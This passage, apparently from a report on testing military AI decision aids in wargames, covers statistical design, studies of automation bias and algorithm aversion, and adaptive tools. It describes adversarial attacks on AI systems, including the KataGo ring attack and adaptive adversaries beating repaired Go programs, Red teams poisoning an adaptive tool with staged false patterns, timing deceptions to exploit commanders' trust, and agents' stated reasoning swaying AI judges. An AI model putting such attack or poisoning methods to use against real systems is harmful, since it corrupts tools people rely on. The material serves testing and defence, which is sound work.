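The four-group design needs many more games than a comparison of two groups. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the games are unpaired, organisers need about 128 games, 32 in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a tool-specific loss of 10 points. Detecting a difference of the same size between two groups would take 32 games in total. At two or three games a day, 128 games would take about 50 days. Pairing the games would reduce the number needed, and organisers with less time can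 still look for individual weaknesses.

### Reproducing a weakness and testing the repair

Before trying a trick, Red should write down what it expects the tool and the commander to do. Otherwise, players may mistake a lucky result for a successful plan. The data collectors should save the game position from just before the trick and record the tool's version, settings, inputs and output, along with the commander's decision.

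Another team can then replay that position several times with the trick and several times without it. Each replay needs a commander who has not yet seen the trick. Suppose commanders send the reserve the wrong way in seven of ten replays with a false report, and in one of ten without it. If the report made no difference, a gap this large in that direction would arise about one time in 100. If Red used both a false report and a feint, the team should also test each alone to see which one matters.

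After developers repair a tool, testers need to try variations of the original trick as well as the trick itself. KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to a small fraction of its training games, after which the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program, which was searching 4,096 positions per move, by using a slightly different version of the same trick.

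Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. A May 2024 version of KataGo, with more than twice as much training against the attack, still lost 56 per cent of games to a new adversary while searching 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the defence. The defence did help, because the adversary won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions. A third program, built on a different type of neural network, lost 78 per cent of its games. The researchers conclude that defending against any one fixed attack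 takes little computing, but that none of the three defences stopped an attacker who could adapt.

A retest should therefore include the original trick, variations the developers have not seen, and a new search by a Red that knows about the repair. The organisers should also repeat some games against a blind Red, since the repair may have made the tool worse in ordinary play. If the developers taught the tool to ignore parked vehicles because Red had used dummies, it might now miss real ones.

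If Red finds no weaknesses, the organisers should report how thoroughly it searched. "Six officers with a copy of the tool failed to break it in 60 hours" is much more informative to a buyer than "no weaknesses found", because the buyer can compare those 60 hours with the time an enemy would have.

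## How commanders use, misuse and ignore the advice

Even if Red never fools the tool, it can still fail to help Blue, because the commander may ignore it. Algorithm aversion is the habit of rejecting machine advice that one should accept. Automation bias, the opposite habit, leads to errors of commission, in which the commander follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which he fails to act because the tool gave no alert. For example, he may leave a southern road unwatched because the screen shows nothing there.

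*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of aversion from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Why a good tool may not help

Advice can only change a decision if it differs from what the commander already intended. Suppose a commander makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and would get 70 right alone. The tool gets 80 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to his. The table shows how often two such commanders do what the tool recommends.

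| Commander's first decision | Tool's advice | Number of decisions | Commander A does as advised | Commander B does as advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total agreement with the tool** | | 100 | 84 | 84 |
| **Right final decisions** | | 100 | 88 | 68 |

Each commander agrees with the tool in 84 of 100 decisions and changes his mind in 22. But A makes 88 right decisions, more than either he or the tool would have made alone, while B makes 68, two fewer than he would have made without the tool. An observer who recorded only how often each commander agreed with the tool would think they used it equally well.

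A and B differ in the two middle rows, where the tool and the commander disagree. There, A accepts 83 per cent of the good advice and 14 per cent of the bad, while B accepts 42 per cent of the good and 86 per cent of the bad. A commander might prefer the bad advice because it can look more convincing. A recommendation based on dummy tanks comes with clear drone pictures of a column of armour, while a correct one may depend on a few faint signals.

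### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to respond. The cadet gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, also aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

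The main analysis used the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and members of the public did so 18.2 per cent of the time, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they had read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they had read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

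Military training may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but they were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, which is about what people would get by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in resistance remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took the test. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

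Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's, far above the rates of automation bias on the same basis (3.9 and 9.0 per cent). These aversion figures are probably much too high. The researchers say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their count of 516 cadet trials is almost exactly the number in which an AI gave any advice in the easier rounds. They therefore seem to have counted cadets who were already right as rejecting correct advice. If cadets were right as often as they were during practice, that would explain about 200 of the 229 supposed cases of aversion. The other 30 or so would be real refusals, out of about 60 chances. That is still a high rate, but the calculation is rough, and Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from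 confidence in one's first answer.

Stronger evidence of aversion comes from two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting aid. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

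The Israeli gap shows that participants preferred human sources, but not that those who did so decided badly. A participant who distrusted the software was right to refuse a strike that would have killed too many civilians. It is also uncertain whether people approve simulated strikes as they would real ones. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reproduces the study's abstract, points out that the study itself mentions reports of operators in Gaza approving an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect.

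In a third set of experiments, machine advice had no detectable effect. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watch 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. In each clip, a stranger appeared who might be carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The trainees could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

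Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees chose correctly, although the task was hard enough for help to matter. In the sharper videos of one scene, the published coefficients imply that trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera. They usually shot the man with the camera, and a label reading "camera" could have prevented many of these mistakes if they had trusted it.

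But with only 81 participants, the experiments could have missed a useful effect. The standard errors for the same videos suggest that, compared with incorrect labels, correct ones might have more than doubled the odds of a right decision or might have cut them by about 40 per cent. Dobos and colleagues had also told the trainees that labels could be wrong, and suspect that some trainees ignored the labels for that reason.

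### Why the results differ

The three studies measured different things, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kahn and colleagues counted changes of mind, the Israeli researchers compared approval of strikes suggested by people and by software, and Dobos and colleagues tested whether the tool affected how often decisions were correct. The same commander could rarely give in to bad advice, prefer a human source for the most serious decisions, and do no better with the tool than without it.

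The tasks also differed from a commander's. The cadets and the Australian trainees could look at the aircraft or the stranger for themselves, and people tend to trust their own eyes. A commander who receives an estimate of a hidden enemy's location has much less to check it against. He may depend on the tool more than these participants did, so the low rates of automation bias in the aircraft task may not apply to him.

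The evidence about stakes and information is better than the evidence about training. The Israeli researchers varied the expected collateral damage within their experiments, and Kahn and colleagues randomly varied what cadets read about the adviser's testing, but attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned. A more direct test of training would randomly divide similar officers into two groups, teach one group about the tool's typical errors, and give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice.

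More information can make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. The abstract of the Israeli study says that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites other research in which people trusted explanations too much. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of both good and bad advice by 30 percentage points when the tool and the commander disagree. With the numbers in the table, the commander gains about seven right decisions and loses four. If Red's deceptions reduce the tool's accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent, he gains about five and loses eight, so an explanation that helps in a trial without deception can do harm in a trial with it.

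### Decisions with consequences

None of these experiments shows what happens when one decision affects the next. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, players had five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use in defence, and another how many to send on the attack. Games lasted up to seven minutes, and players made one decision a minute, with 30 seconds for each. The analysis covers 26 video game players, who each played six games.

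Parakh and Feigh deliberately used poorly trained advisers in the easiest games. The fully trained advisers in the harder games could also give bad advice, partly because the game was less predictable than the environment they had trained in. The defence adviser tended to launch several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players did better when they waited and launched them gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad result many players delayed their attacks and kept the same approach to defence. After heavy losses they also tended to become more defensive overall, although a more daring defence would have served them better. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and so corrected the wrong adviser's recommendations.

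Delayed feedback is a plausible cause of the mistakes. Players could see both sides' scores during the game, but a change in the score might result from any of several earlier decisions, and the final result came only after the whole series. However, the experiment cannot show that delay caused the mistakes, because it had no comparison group with immediate feedback. The researchers also inferred what players blamed from how they played. They had asked players about the advisers' errors but did not analyse the answers. A player who knew that the defence was at fault but did not know how to fix it might also have held back his attack as a precaution. The best strategy was only the one that had scored best in these games, against an enemy that followed fixed rules.

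Misplaced blame would matter a great deal in a longer wargame. Suppose Blue loses the town because it followed bad advice about the reserve, but the commander blames a correct warning about the bridge for distracting him. In the next game, he ignores warnings and still trusts the advice about the reserve. To detect this, observers can ask him after each game which recommendation hurt him most, then replay the battle from a saved position, changing only his response to that recommendation.

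Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously, provides a test with live human opponents. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes PHOLUS, an adviser based on Cicero, an AI that plays the game itself. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 games that included human players. PHOLUS suggests to a person the moves Cicero would have made and the messages it would have sent. In the PHOLUS study, players received advice on moves, on messages, on both or on neither.

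Novices accepted 32.6 per cent of the advice on moves and 6.3 per cent of the advice on messages, both higher rates than among experienced players. This fits the idea that people rely on a tool more when they are less sure of themselves. Accepting more advice could help novices, who may have the most to gain from such a strong adviser, or hurt them, because they are less able to notice its mistakes.

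The low percentages do not necessarily mean that players ignored the adviser. PHOLUS recalculated its advice every time the player sent a message. If a player saw three versions of the recommended moves in a turn and followed the last one exactly, counting each version separately would give an acceptance rate of 33 per cent. Wargame organisers face the same problem with any tool that updates continuously. They should count each decision once and compare it with the advice on the screen when the commander gave the order.

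Advice on messages is even harder to evaluate. A player who makes the moves Cicero recommends but negotiates in his own way may give an ally a promise that those moves break. Good advice can fail if the player follows only part of it, so records of accepted advice should show which parts he followed.

### Measuring reliance in a wargame

To fill in a table like the one above, observers need to know what the commander would have done without the advice. At chosen moments, the control cell can blank the tool's display, ask the commander for a provisional decision and his confidence in it, and then restore the display. His final order shows whether the advice changed his mind. His confidence matters when the tool makes the same mistake he did, because he will probably keep his plan but may stop looking for evidence against it.

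Asking a commander for a first decision can change his final one. After saying he will send the reserve south, he may be reluctant to back down, or he may have thought about the problem more carefully than usual. Organisers can check for this by asking for a first decision at only a randomly selected half of the chosen moments, then comparing his final decisions in the two halves.

Researchers also need enough bad advice to study. A good tool might make only one serious mistake in a game, so the control cell can plant errors, such as a recommendation to send the reserve towards a decoy. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because researchers learn very little from seeing a commander reject an absurd recommendation. They should also be fairly rare. The AI advice in the West Point experiment was wrong about half the time, which is acceptable in a 12-minute survey, but a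 commander who suffered the consequences of such advice in a battle would soon stop listening to it.

Errors should be planted in short replays from saved positions, which yield more decisions per day, and not in the games that compare the tool with a human staff, where they would lower the tool's score. Estimates will still be imprecise. If commanders accept 10 of 20 planted errors, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent, and the range is wider if the same few commanders make all 20 decisions.

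Sometimes the control cell should suppress a correct alert instead of planting a false one. If Red's trucks are on the southern road and the tool shows nothing, observers can record whether Blue sends a patrol to look. This measures errors of omission, which Kahn and colleagues could not study because their participants always received advice before they could revise an answer.

Researchers can test whether a commander distrusts machines in particular by having a staff officer deliver the same recommendations in some of the replays. A commander who rejects good advice equally often from the officer and the software is probably confident in his own plan rather than distrustful of machines. Changing the software's explanations may do little for him, but it might help a commander who rejects only the software's advice.

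What commanders are told about the tool also affects how they use its advice. The Australian warning that labels could be wrong may have led trainees to dismiss them all, and a promise that the tool is reliable could have the opposite effect. Telling commanders the tool's measured error rate and the conditions in which it usually fails is more realistic, because a competent army would tell its officers the same. Commanders also have to be free to reject the advice, which those using RAID in 2005 largely were not.

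### How Red can exploit trust

In the West Point experiment, the AI was wrong about randomly chosen aircraft. In a wargame, Red can try to time the tool's failure for when the commander trusts it. Red might begin with three small but genuine attacks from the north. The tool predicts all three correctly, and the commander sees that sending the reserve north works. Red then parks its dummy vehicles in the north and attacks from the south.

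Some evidence suggests that this could work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias among people whose software was consistently accurate than among those whose software varied in accuracy. Parakh and Feigh cite an experiment in which people relied more heavily on an AI if its early suggestions were correct. No opponent arranged the sequence in either case, but Red could use the same tendency.

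Building trust is worthwhile for Red only if it adds more to the trick's average gain than Red loses in the process. Take the earlier example of a trick that fools the tool eight times in ten and the commander in half of those cases. If success is worth 30 points, the trick gains Red an average of 12. If the tool first predicts three genuine attacks correctly, and this raises the commander's acceptance to 90 per cent, the average gain rises to 21.6. Red therefore benefits if it loses less than 9.6 points in total on the three attacks, which is more likely when it can use small probes than when it has to risk its best troops.

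A survey that presents one decision would put this commander's acceptance rate at 50 per cent and miss the danger. Organisers can measure the effect by planting the same bad recommendation at the same point in a battle, after three correct predictions for half the commanders and after a mixture of right and wrong ones for the rest. About 20 commanders in each group would give a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 90 per cent. Each can take part only once, because after the trick he will know what to expect. (How users change over many games is a separate problem.)

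Red should also attempt this in free play, where it cannot see the commander's screen and has to judge from Blue's actions how much he trusts the tool. If the reserve leaves within a minute of every northern probe, he is probably following the tool. If it waits for a patrol to confirm the attack, he is not, and Red may do better to save its troops.

Blue could make it a rule to commit the reserve only after a patrol or a second sensor has confirmed the tool's warning. Red would then have to fool both the tool and the second source. But the rule would also delay the reserve when an attack is real, so a test of it needs to include real attacks as well as false warnings. If waiting loses Blue 4 points in each real attack and saves 20 points on each false warning, the rule raises Blue's average score only when more than one warning in six is false.

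## When the tool changes during play

A commander who has lost a town by following bad advice will probably use the tool differently in the next game. By then the tool may also have changed, because it retains information from the last battle or because its developers have fixed it. An adaptive tool, whose behaviour changes with what it encounters during or between games, is harder to test than a fixed one because it changes over the series of games used to test it.

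### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is a growing context. An LLM processes the conversation each time it answers, so its advice in the second hour of a battle depends on what the officer typed in the first. The model stays the same, and starting a new conversation undoes the effect. An assistant like GenAI.mil would presumably change this way during a game.

Some newer systems also keep notes from one session to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tracks ships for a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the system passes on both sightings and its own inferences without marking which are which. Its behaviour can therefore change from week to week while its version number stays the same. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent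 Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues include lasting memory in their general design for systems of this type, but caution that a deployed one may look different.

A second kind of change is learning from data, which alters the model itself. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining from online learning, in which a system updates itself as new data arrive. An online learner could revise its estimate of Red's habits after every ambush. Few published accounts describe military AI advisers that do this mid-battle. In a US Army test-bed called ARL Battlespace, simple AI agents learned from how people had played, which is closer to periodic retraining.

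Developers can also change the tool between games, as they did in the DASH trials and after the ring attack on KataGo.

Finally, people learn about the tool. The two advisers in Parakh and Feigh's naval game had finished training before play began, but the players' strategies changed from one game to the next. Players who used the most aggressive strategy often abandoned it after a bad result and were more likely to keep it after a good one. Red also learns, so Blue's scores can rise or fall even when the software stays the same.

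### What an average hides

Suppose a Blue side always scores 70 with a human staff. With an adaptive tool, it scores 66 in the first game and gains a point in each game after that, reaching 77 in the twelfth. Its average with the tool is 71.5, so an ordinary comparison of averages would show the tool 1.5 points ahead of the staff, even though it was 4 points behind in the first game and 7 ahead in the last.

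The result depends on how many games are played. After four games the tool would be losing by an average of 2.5 points, and after nine games the result would be an exact draw. Varying the order of test and control games stops practice from favouring one adviser, but the results still come from 12 different versions of the tool.

The right figure depends on which version of the tool the army will use, and the 1.5-point average fits neither version. If every unit receives a copy of the tool as it stood in the twelfth game, the 7-point lead matters most. If each unit starts with an untrained copy, its first four battles will go a total of 10 points worse than they would have with a staff.

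Early games in a series can affect how the tool behaves in later ones. If Red attacks from the north in the first three games, the tool may learn to watch the north and neglect the south. Another copy that faced southern attacks first would develop differently. Richard and colleagues point out that standard tests treat repeated trials as independent, whereas an agent's early behaviour affects what it does later. Organisers therefore need several series, each beginning with a new copy of the tool and players who have not encountered it.

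Organisers may need to run many series. If chance makes single-game scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, one series of 12 games measures the gain per game with a standard error of 0.84 points, almost as large as the one-point gain. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, organisers would need about six series, or 72 games, which would take 24 to 36 days at the pace of the RAID experiments. If some copies learn faster than others, organisers would need more series.

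Organisers should report the whole learning curve, including its worst point and the number of games the tool took to overtake the staff. A curve averaged over several series gives a fairer estimate of the worst point than the lowest single score does. Even if a tool never changes, the lowest of 12 scores will typically be about 16 points below the tool's average when the standard deviation is 10.

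### Separating the tool's learning from Red's

The example so far assumes that Red learns nothing. Suppose instead that Red discovers tricks that work against the tool but not against the staff, and so takes back half a point per game. Blue's score with the tool then rises only from 66 to 71.5, and its average of 68.75 is now below the staff's.

An observer who saw only these scores could not tell how much the tool and Red had each improved. The same curve would come from a tool that gained half a point a game against a Red that learned nothing, or from one that gained two points a game while Red took back one and a half. Against a new enemy who had not studied the tools, the half-point tool would score 71.5 in the twelfth game, the original tool 77, and the two-point tool 88.

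Organisers can separate the two effects by saving a frozen version of the tool, which cannot change, before the first game. They later play both the frozen and the current version against the same practised Red. In the example, the scores would be as follows.

| Version of the tool | Score against a fresh Red | Score against Red after 11 games |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen before game 1 | 66 | 60.5 |
| Current in game 12 | 77 | 71.5 |

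Both versions face equally practised opponents in the right-hand column, so the 11-point difference between them there comes from the tool. The frozen version is the same in both columns, so its 5.5-point loss comes from Red.

The same method separates the Blue commander's learning from the tool's improvement. If 4 of the 11 points came from his growing skill with the tool, he would bring that skill to the frozen version too, which would then score 64.5 against the practised Red instead of 60.5. The remaining 7 points would come from improvement in the tool. The commander should not know which version he has, though he may notice if the old one lacks something he has come to rely on.

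Real results may not add up exactly. If Red's tricks exploit patterns that the tool learned during play, they may not work on the frozen version. The frozen version might then score 64 against the practised Red instead of 60.5, which would suggest that the tool had developed new weaknesses along with its new skills.

This comparison requires many games. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, organisers need about nine pairs, or 18 games, to have a good chance of detecting an 11-point difference. That is more games than the original series had, and Red would keep learning throughout. It is better to play frozen games alongside the others from the start, although this doubles the number of games and Red spends half its time practising against a tool that never changes. The staff's control games should be spread over the same period, because a real staff will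 improve too.

### Cheaper checks and what they miss

Testers can also run a frozen copy alongside the current tool, giving it the same reports but showing its advice to nobody. This needs no extra games. Richard and colleagues similarly propose that, for tools in service, testers periodically feed a sample of live inputs to a preserved copy of the certified version. If the two copies disagree about where Red is, the control cell can check which is right, but if they recommend different plans, testers can't tell from the comparison which was better, because Blue carried out only one.

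An LLM may answer the same question differently twice, so some disagreement between the frozen and current versions of a tool does not show that the tool has changed. Testers should first measure how often two identical frozen copies disagree. If the copies differ on 15 per cent of questions, a 20 per cent disagreement between the frozen and current versions is weak evidence of change. Testers may be unable to freeze the tool if it relies on a commercial model that the supplier can update without warning.

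Saved versions and full logs make the other checks possible. Each saved version needs to include the tool's memory, instructions, data sources and connected software as well as the model, because the advice depends on all of them. Logs show which memories the tool consulted but not which one changed its advice. To find out, testers can alter one memory at a time and ask the same question again. This is much easier if the tool records the source of each memory when the memory is created, which Richard and colleagues say deployed systems rarely do. The logs also need protection because they will contain a detailed record of Blue's plans.

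Testers can load several saved versions of the tool into the same saved game position and have new commanders play on from there. This compares the versions under equal conditions, but the team must restore the tool to its saved state after each replay, or it will learn from the test.

An even easier check is to give the tool the same 20 situations, such as a partly hidden convoy or a suspicious lull, after every round and score its estimates. Testers should use a temporary copy of the tool and delete it afterwards, so that the tool used in play doesn't learn the questions. They should also keep the questions from the developers, who might otherwise tune the tool to them. With only 20 situations, a rise from 14 right answers to 16 could easily be chance. Because no opponent is playing, testers cannot use this check to detect what Red has learned.

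Recommended plans have no single right answer, so testers may be tempted to have another AI judge them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. A tool that learned to explain itself more persuasively might therefore seem to have become better at planning. Explanations can sway human judges too, so testers could remove the explanations before anyone marks the plans.

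Organisers can bring in a fresh Red team halfway through and again at the end to see how the tool would do against an enemy who had not studied it. However, trained teams are hard to find, and if a new team is stronger than the last, the tool could seem to have got worse. Each new team should therefore play against both the current and the frozen version. Because a team is no longer fresh after its first game, organisers should vary which version each team faces first.

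The simplest remedy is to reset the tool after every game by clearing its memory and reloading the original model. Every game then tests the same software, and the usual methods apply. But a reset can remove the feature that the army wanted. Richard and colleagues make this objection about the ship-tracking system, which is useful because it carries its picture from one watch to the next. In the worked example, a tool reset after every game would never get past 66 points. Resets also don't erase what the players remember. *Serious Games* (2025) models people as adapting quickly when they first encounter an AI and then levelling off. If that is right, a few practice games would remove much of the players' early learning from the results.

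### When Red teaches the tool

Red can teach an adaptive tool something false and exploit the error in a later battle. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) warns that the more adaptable a classifier is, the easier it is to manipulate. The warning concerns software that detects cyberattacks, but the same danger applies to a tool that learns what an attack on a town looks like.

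For example, Red might send empty trucks down the southern road before each of three attacks from the north. The tool learns to treat trucks there as harmless and stops reporting them. In the fourth battle, the trucks carry Red's main force. The attack may surprise even a commander who distrusts the tool, because he receives no warning to accept or reject.

The false lesson may also spread. A tool that has learned to ignore trucks on one road might ignore them at a river crossing 50 kilometres away. To measure this, testers need situations that Red does not influence, chosen before the deception begins and kept secret from Red. They save a copy of the tool before Red's campaign, then test that copy and the later version on those situations after the campaign.

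They also need a third version that has played the same number of games against a Red that was not trying to corrupt it, because ordinary learning changes a tool's answers too. If the original version judges 32 of 40 situations correctly, the version from the ordinary games 34, and the version from the deceptive games 26, then Red's deception lowered the score by eight. A before-and-after comparison would show a loss of only six, because it would miss the two-situation improvement the tool would have made through ordinary play.

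The strength of the evidence from a difference of eight depends on the individual answers. If the deceived copy failed on eight situations that the other copy got right, and did better on none, a split this lopsided would arise by chance less than one time in 100. If it failed on 12 and did better on four, a split at least as lopsided would arise by chance about one time in 13. Either result would cover only one campaign and one pair of copies, so testers should repeat the exercise with another Red team and a different deception.

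After finding the damage, testers should try to undo it. They can tell the tool that the trucks were a trick and then present the same 40 situations again. Richard and colleagues cite research in which false information continued to influence agents after attempts to correct it, and note that old and updated memories can coexist. The original report may be gone while a summary based on it remains. If correction fails, Blue can return to the version saved before the campaign, but it will lose everything useful the tool has learned since.

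Red may also be able to corrupt a tool through its user. Some AI systems adapt to a user by learning from his edits to their suggestions. Parakh and Feigh's players often changed the wrong part of their strategy after a defeat. A tool that learned from their corrections might recommend the same mistake in the next game, and the player would take the recommendation as confirmation.

### What researchers have tried

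No published wargame with human players on both sides appears to have tested any of these remedies on a tool that changes. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented military testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts, but ran no experiments. They acknowledge that methods borrowed from other fields remain untested in command and control, and that classified programmes may have gone further.

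Some laboratory evidence supports parts of the method. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment that varied an agent's memories while keeping its surroundings and software tools the same, with a memoryless agent as the control. The experimenters found that accumulated memories changed the agent's behaviour. This supports comparing saved and cleared versions, although the agent faced no opponent trying to defeat it in battle.

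Few studies examine a person and an AI adapting to each other, and those that do are often small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists a table-carrying experiment with 69 participants and a robot navigation experiment with seven. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts eight works in which the AI adapts to people, 12 in which people adapt to the AI, and seven in which both adapt. It finds that almost nothing measures whether this adaptation makes the pair better over time, which a learning curve from a wargame would show.

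The same review warns that repeated AI advice can wear away the knowledge that made the person useful. Organisers could check for this by having the commander play without the tool before and after the series. If he scores 60 alone at the start and 56 at the end, some of the tool's apparent advantage may come from his getting worse. A second group of commanders who never use the tool would show whether the score dropped because Red improved instead.

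In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), ten people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They faced an opponent with a fixed strategy, one that switched strategy once, and an AI. People adapted to the switch more slowly than the best language model did, but cooperated more afterwards. The study was small and its game much simpler than a wargame, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a Red cell would adapt to a tool.

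Parakh and Feigh's experiment shows how hard it is to study even one kind of change. They had 16 players play easy and hard games in one order and 10 in another, to see whether an early hard game had lasting effects. But they combined the two groups for their main analysis, so the published results do not isolate the effect of order.

The US Army Research Laboratory has built a wargame that could be used for such experiments. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, describe ARL Battlespace, a networked game with people and AI agents on both sides. They hope eventually to develop decision aids that adapt to soldiers while the soldiers adapt to them, even when information is deceptive. Their pilot work did not compare an adaptive adviser with a frozen one.

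### Official guidance

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing, requires test plans to specify when, how and how often developers train a model, including during a test. Testers must track versions of the model and its data, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. They must also plan for data poisoning, the corruption of the data an AI learns from, and support ways of returning to an earlier version if the system misbehaves. These rules would help with a tool that retrains between games. But the manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so it does not cover advisers built on LLMs.

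The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any particular test. It too leaves generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later editions. A Department of Defense research and engineering page calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and recommends that testing continue after a system enters service. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) cites American policy documents dating back to 2019 to support continuous testing throughout a model's life.

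Continuous testing needs a rule for when to test again. Richard and colleagues found that existing practice usually ties retesting to a declared software release, so a tool that changes only through its memory would never trigger a retest. They suggest that a measured change in behaviour should also reopen the approval, and that test results should have expiry conditions, with someone responsible for enforcing them.

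A rule for when to repeat wargames after a tool changes needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose testers compare a tool with the previous month's version and order new wargames if its score has fallen by three points. A tool that loses one point a month will pass every check and be 12 points worse after a year. If testers instead compared it with a frozen copy of the version the army approved, they would order new wargames in the third month.

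## When the opposing force is an AI

Every new round of wargames needs an opposing force, and trained Red cells are scarce and expensive. An AI Red could play hundreds of games, at any hour. But the result of each game would then depend on a second piece of software, and the organisers would have to show that it was a reasonable substitute for a human enemy.

### How an AI Red chooses its moves

Automated opponents date from the Cold War. In 1980 RAND, an American research organisation, began building its Strategy Assessment Center, a computer system that could simulate a war between the superpowers with or without human players. One program played the United States (Blue) and another the Soviet Union (Red). A third made decisions for all other countries, and a fourth calculated the results of the fighting. The programs followed rules drawn from expert knowledge, and their assessments of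 the war could be wrong because their information was late or incomplete.

A scripted Red still works this way, comparing the situation with a list of rules such as "if Blue's reserve goes north, attack from the south". Analysts can explain its every move, but a Blue commander who works out the rule can pretend to send the reserve north and wait for Red in the south.

A search-based Red simulates each of its options, along with Blue's likely replies and its own next moves, then scores the resulting positions and picks the option with the best score. RAID predicted Red's moves in much the same way. This kind of Red can find moves that nobody wrote into a rule, but it depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the scoring formula.

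A Red trained by self-play plays a huge number of games against copies of itself. After each game, the training adjusts a neural network to make moves that led to wins more likely. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that combines this training with search during play. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player sees where the opponent's 40 pieces are but not what they are. According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Ataraxos uses a second network to estimate the hidden pieces before it plans a move. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the game's most successful player, by 15 wins to one, with four draws. Training it cost less than $8,000, so a very strong opponent need not be expensive if a fast and exact simulator exists.

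An LLM playing Red reads a description of the situation and writes its orders in words, so it can choose sanctions, press statements or anything else a person could describe. This suits a political crisis better than a firefight. The LLM does not calculate the effects of its orders unless its designers connect it to a simulator. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform on which LLMs play allies or adversaries in open-ended games, sometimes with personas based on public information about historical leaders. In-Q-Tel, a firm that works with the CIA, built the platform.

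### The Arctic game

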